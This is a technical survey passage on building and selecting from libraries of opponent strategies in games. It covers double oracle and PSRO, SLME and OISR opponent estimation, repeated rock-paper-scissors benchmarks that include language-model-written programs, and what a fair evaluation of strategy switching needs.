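A guarantee relative to the best entry in a library means little if every entry is poor. *Strategic Reasoning in Digital Zero-Sum Games* (Tavares, 2017) describes MegaBot, a StarCraft program whose library consists of three other complete programs. It picks one before each match and learns from the results which to pick. MegaBot did better than each of the three and finished in the top half of two competitions. It placed no higher because none of the three could beat the strongest entrants.

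### Scripts and recordings

Most of the libraries described so far began with hand-written scripts, including the nine policies in the Wargus tests. Scripts take little effort to write and inspect, and a simulator can run them immediately. But they contain only what their author thought of. Tavares points out that a solution to the game of choosing among scripts isn't valid for the full game, where an opponent can exploit the agent with low-level actions that no script contains.

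Recorded play is a second source of tactics. A designer can cut recordings of red's games into short segments, describe each segment by a few numbers (how many robots crossed the midline, how far apart they were), and use a clustering algorithm to group similar segments. Each group becomes a candidate tactic. The groups depend on which numbers the designer chose, so two groups may need the same response, and one group may contain segments that need different responses. The designer still has to fit a policy to each group, and the recordings contain nothing about situations that never arose, which is the weakness Johanson and Bowling found in their poker models.

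Another option is to fit a short program to the recordings. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) does this for repeated rock-paper-scissors, fitting separate programs to people and to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It searches for these programs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model keeps modifying programs and builds on those that score well.

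### Growing a library by repeated best response

A designer can also start with almost nothing and let each side's policies generate the other's. The basic method is double oracle, which *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) credits to McMahan and colleagues (2003). For a two-player zero-sum game, it works as follows:

1. Give each side a list containing one policy.
2. Record the average payoff of every pairing in a table.
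3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives a mixture of policies for each side.
4. For each side, find a best response to the other side's mixture among all the policies in the game.
5. Add the new policies to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither best response improves on the current equilibrium.

If the running example is zero-sum and starts with B1 and T1, the lists grow like this:

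| Agent's list | Opponent's list | Equilibrium of the table | Agent's payoff | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | T1 | B1 against T1 | 10 | T2 |
| B1 | T1, T2 | B1 against T2 | 0 | B2 |
| B1, B2 | T1, T2 | Even mixtures on both sides | 5 | R |
| B1, B2, R | T1, T2 | R against an even mixture | 6 | None |

R comes last because it is the best response only to a mixture of the two tactics, so a designer who prepared one response per tactic would have left it out.

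At every stage, the value of the full game lies between the payoff the agent's mixture guarantees and the payoff a best response earns against the opponent's mixture. In the third row, these are 5 and 6. When the two payoffs are equal, neither side can gain by changing its mixture, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. With finitely many policies the loop must end, but in the worst case only after adding all of them.

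*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which extend this loop to large games. In PSRO, each entry in the table is a complete policy, and reinforcement learning supplies the best responses. Step 3 may also use a mixture other than the equilibrium. The level-k library in the pursuit game came from a simpler loop, in which each policy responds only to the opposing policy one level below.

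The stopping rule is less reliable when responses are learned, because training may miss an improvement that exists. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that exact checks are feasible only in small discrete games.

A more serious problem for the planner is that the loop moves toward an equilibrium. Weak policies get little or no weight in the mixtures, so later responses gain little or nothing by exploiting them. According to the 2017 paper, responses to equilibrium strategies can't generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. A real adversary with a crude habit, such as always attacking down the left, may spend most of its time in those parts.

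*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) looks for responses to a wide range of mixtures. If a mixture has a unique best response, small changes to the mixture leave that response unchanged, so spreading the mixtures out helps find different responses. In the running example, best responses to three well-spaced mixtures include all three responses, while best responses to a hundred mixtures close to 90% T1 include only B1.

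### How many tactics to keep

A larger library covers more opponents, but its members may be harder to tell apart. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) uses a library of 19 rock-paper-scissors strategies. One plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and another with 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. If the opponent is using the first, an agent that starts with even odds between the two needs about 156 rounds on average before the odds reach 100 to 1 in favour of that strategy. Five rounds are enough to tell a player that always plays rock from one that plays at random.

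In this case the confusion does no harm, because paper is the best response to both strategies, and a designer could merge them. More generally, suppose the agent's payoffs and its observations both differ by about ε between two tactics. The agent then loses roughly ε per round until it can tell them apart, which takes roughly 1/ε² rounds, for a total loss of about 1/ε. In a phase of N rounds, the loss also can't exceed about εN. The agent therefore loses little when the tactics are nearly identical or very different. It loses the most, about √N per phase, when they differ by around 1/√N.

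This reasoning fails when the agent can't see the differences that affect its payoff. Two red tactics might look the same to blue's cameras but call for opposite responses. Blue should still keep both in the library, because its belief will stay divided between them and it can then choose a response that does reasonably well against both.

The number of tactics matters less than their similarity. With equal initial beliefs, going from 10 tactics to 100 lowers the true tactic's starting probability from 1/10 to 1/100. If every added tactic were as easy to rule out as T2 is in the running example, the agent would need about three more reports to compensate. The table of pairings grows faster, from 100 entries to 10,000.

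### Members, mixtures and outsiders

An opponent may follow one member of the library throughout, mix several members, or do something that no mixture of members reproduces. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) tested all three cases in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*. Their mixing opponent draws a member at random before each play of the game and follows it throughout that play. The probabilities stay the same, so the opponent's overall strategy is fixed even though the member it follows can change between plays.

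Plain Bayesian updating handles such an opponent badly because it assumes that a single member produced every observation. Suppose the opponent in the running example chooses T1 with probability 0.55 in every round, independently of the past. The scout reports "north" 53% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, "north" leads by 60 reports on average, which puts the odds on T1 at 4^60 to 1. The agent therefore plays B1 and averages 5.5 a round, although R would earn 6.

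Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, Strategy Library Mixture Estimation or SLME, estimates how often the opponent uses each member:

1. For each observed play t and member m, calculate q_t^m, the probability of what the agent saw if the opponent was following m. Where something stayed hidden, such as the opponent's card, add up the probabilities of all the possibilities.
2. Give all M members equal weight, π_m = 1/M.
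3. For each play, calculate the probability that member m produced it, given the current weights: γ_t^m = π_m q_t^m / Σ_r π_r q_t^r.
4. Set each π_m to the average of γ_t^m over all the plays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle, then play a best response to the whole mixture.

With 530 "north" reports in 1,000, the estimated weight of T1 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.518 and then 0.530, and settles at 0.55. At that weight the best response is R.

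The log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, so they can't settle on an inferior answer. After k repetitions, the average log-likelihood per play is within log M/(k + 1) of its maximum. This bound holds because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best weights and the current ones starts at no more than log M, and each repetition reduces it by at least the remaining shortfall per play, which never grows.

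If the opponent is a mixture of members and the agent keeps exploring all its options, the agent's regret also tends to zero as plays accumulate. The proof assumes that the agent sees its own payoff after each play. Two opponent strategies that produce the same observations whatever the agent does then produce the same payoffs, so the agent loses nothing by confusing them.

For opponents outside the library, Nguyen and colleagues propose Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction (OISR). It estimates the opponent's action probabilities directly by combining expected action counts with a small number of imaginary observations. Ganzfried's earlier method does this for every situation in the game, while OISR covers only those that the recorded plays could have passed through. OISR fits 269 times faster on average when the agent moves first and 32 times faster when it moves second.

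The tests used Leduc hold'em and two versions of Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which players divide items without knowing how much the other side values them. The libraries held 48 strategies for Leduc and 60 for each negotiation game. The table gives normalised regret, where 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the regret of an agent that assumes the opponent picks its actions uniformly at random. The amount of data is in plays per opponent information set. In Leduc, one play per information set means 468 hands.

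| Opponent | Bayesian updating | SLME | OISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library member | Below 0.07 with 0.01 plays | Below 0.01 with 1 play | Below 0.07 with 10 to 100 plays |
| Mixture of members | 0.07 to 0.15 with any amount | Below 0.01 with 1 play | Below 0.07 with 10 to 100 plays |
| Outside the library | About 1 or worse with any amount | About 1 or worse with any amount | 0.021 to 0.058 with 100 plays |

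A library is very valuable when it fits the opponent. In Leduc hold'em, Bayesian updating did well after only five hands against opponents in the library. When the opponent didn't fit the library, the results were no better than assuming uniform play, and more data didn't help.

This was an especially hard test for a library, though, because Nguyen and colleagues drew the outsiders' action probabilities at random, independently in every situation. The average of all such opponents is uniform play, so the agent that assumes uniform play starts with the best response available before it sees any data. Adversaries with a purpose probably have more in common with the library than these outsiders did.

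The agent also played 4,680 hands of Leduc, updating its model after each one. Against library members and mixtures, SLME's normalised regret fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. Against opponents outside the library, OISR's regret averaged 0.49, while the library methods and another method without a library averaged between 1.6 and 3.9. Making OISR's agent explore 10% of the time, which would satisfy the theorem, raised its average regret to 1.4. The comparison doesn't include equilibrium play, so it can't show whether an agent with a poor library should have stopped modelling and played an equilibrium strategy instead.

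None of these opponents keeps one tactic for a stretch of plays and then changes to another. If the opponent plays T1 for 500 rounds and T2 for 500, SLME ignores the order, estimates an even mixture and chooses R for both phases. The belief update with switch probabilities covers both cases, because redrawing the tactic every round is one possible switching rule. The method behind SLME can also estimate switch probabilities, but the likelihood is then no longer concave, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

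An agent can sometimes discover that its opponent is using a tactic outside its library. Mixtures of T1 and T2 produce "north" between 20% and 80% of the time, so a long-run rate of 90% rules them all out. But a new tactic that produces "north" half the time looks exactly like an even mixture. The agent could tell the two apart only by their payoffs, which in the running example it doesn't see until the game is over.

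### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

Random outsiders are an extreme case. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark of 43 human-designed opponents, all programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, and a player scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some programs always play rock or base their throws on the digits of pi. Others look for patterns, and several switch among a fixed set of policies, using whichever is currently most successful.

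The two competition winners themselves select from libraries of strategies. Iocaine Powder makes several predictions of the opponent's next throw, derives six strategies from each (one to beat the prediction, others to beat an opponent that expects this, and so on), and follows the strategy with the best record so far. Greenberg adds more predictors.

Lanctot and colleagues report a player's average score per match against the 43 programs and its loss to the program that beats it most heavily. Subtracting the loss from the average gives a combined score. Hennes, Li and colleagues added results in *Code-Space Response Oracles* in March 2026.

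| Player | Trained on the 43 programs | Average score | Worst loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | No (is one of them) | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| PopRL | Yes | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Iocaine Powder | No (is one of them) | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | No | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Regret minimiser | No | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a language model | No | 193 | 67 | 126 |
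| Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 160 | 38 | 122 |
| Random play | No | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | No | −109 | 423 | −532 |

Random play can't lose in expectation, so its worst loss of 9 shows how noisy these figures are. The worst losses are also only lower bounds on exploitability. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learners to exploit each program, the worst loss within the population averaged 75% of the loss to the learners.

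PopRL is a single policy with memory. In training, it sometimes faces a random member of the population and otherwise faces a second copy of itself that is also learning. This idea comes partly from restricted Nash responses. The regret minimiser chooses among simple rules such as "beat the opponent's last throw", using an algorithm with guarantees over every stretch of play. The language models Chinchilla and Gemma receive the match history as text and predict the opponent's next throw, which takes 1,000 model calls per match.

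Hennes and colleagues kept the PSRO loop but replaced reinforcement learning with a language model. In each of 20 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the code of up to five current opponents and wrote a program to beat them. If the program lost on average, the model used the result to revise the program, up to ten times. Conventional PSRO did far worse than random play, so a sound loop doesn't produce a useful library when the responses it adds are poor.

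When AlphaEvolve searched for the responses, the resulting mixture had a lower worst loss, 25, but its average score was only 50. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium, so the search gains nothing from exploiting them. In three of four comparisons, showing the model the top five opponents gave a better combined score than showing it only those with enough weight in the equilibrium, which was often just the newest one.

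The best program that Gemini wrote averaged 238. Like the competition winners, it is a selector. It has 32 predictors, whose scores fade by 1.5% per throw, so a prediction counts half as much after 46 throws. Each predictor's vote is proportional to the fifth power of its score, so one that is right 60% of the time has 7.6 times the vote of one that is right 40% of the time. The 238 average is biased upward because Hennes and colleagues chose the program by its results on the test population. The five runs of the same variant averaged 168.

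These opponents may not have been new to the language models either, because the programs' code is public. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the training data probably covers strategies for the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Lanctot and colleagues ran a cleaner test against unseen opponents. They trained a network with memory on 33 of the programs and tested it on the other ten, repeating this for 50 different choices of the ten. The network averaged 120 to 130 points a match against the unseen programs, compared with about 220 when it trained and played against all 43. Also training it to identify its opponent raised the average by 11 to 16 points. In a separate experiment, a network trained on 30 programs correctly predicted the remaining programs' throws about 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Programs that people wrote for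 the same contest evidently share patterns that an agent can exploit even in a program it has never played.

All these scores depend on which programs are in the population. Adding ten more programs that always play rock would raise the average score of any player that quickly settles on playing paper. *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, which evaluates 54 agents, therefore treats rankings as meaningful only relative to a stated pool of opponents.

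The pool can also be too small. For repeated Leduc hold'em, Hennes and colleagues used three opponents: an equilibrium player, one that always calls and one that always folds. The best mixture of generated programs averaged 49 a match, compared with 40 for equilibrium play. The mixture's worst loss was only 4, but that was to the equilibrium player, which isn't designed to exploit weaknesses.

### What a fair test includes

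A test of switching has to rule out simpler explanations for a good score. It should compare the selector with each single response in its library, since one of them may do nearly as well, and with a robust fixed policy. In the running example, with random phases averaging 20 rounds, B1 and B2 earn 5 a round, R earns 6, and the selector that waits for two contrary reports earns 8.26. The selector therefore earns 3.26 more a round than B1, but 2.26 more than R, the best fixed choice.

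An oracle that is given the current tactic shows how much a selector could gain. Here the oracle would earn 10, so the selector achieves 57% of the possible improvement over R. In games where a response can do badly if it takes over midway, the oracle should choose the best response from the current position.

Comparing a selector with a single policy trained directly on switching opponents, using the same number of simulated games, shows whether the selector's lead comes from the library or just from its training.

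The remaining two tests use tactics and switching schedules that the designer held back from training. The schedules are easy to overlook, but they can change which policy does better. In the running example, the alarm that did best with phases of 100 rounds did slightly worse than R with phases of five.

The table lists studies that made each comparison, at least in part.

| Comparison | Studies that include it |
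|---|---|
| Single responses from the library | Sailer; Hoang and colleagues; He and colleagues; Foley and Highnam; Kalanther and colleagues |
| Robust fixed policy | Johanson and colleagues; King and colleagues; Lanctot and colleagues |
| One policy trained on the range of opponents | He and colleagues; Smith and colleagues; Kalanther and colleagues; Lanctot and colleagues |
| Oracle that knows the opponent's tactic or strategy | Hernandez-Leal and colleagues; DiGiovanni and Tewari; Foley and Highnam; Kalanther and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |
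| Unseen tactics | Sailer; Johanson and colleagues; Hernandez-Leal and colleagues; Gehring and colleagues; Lanctot and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |
| Unseen switching schedules | Hoang and colleagues |

No study in the table makes all six comparisons. In the third row, only the rock-paper-scissors population includes opponents that change policy during a match. Hoang and colleagues tested new switching rules but did not compare against a directly trained policy, so none of these studies shows which approach performs better when the schedule changes.

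When win rates are near one half, a study needs about 400 games per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in win rate. The head-to-head matches in Wargus had 50 games.
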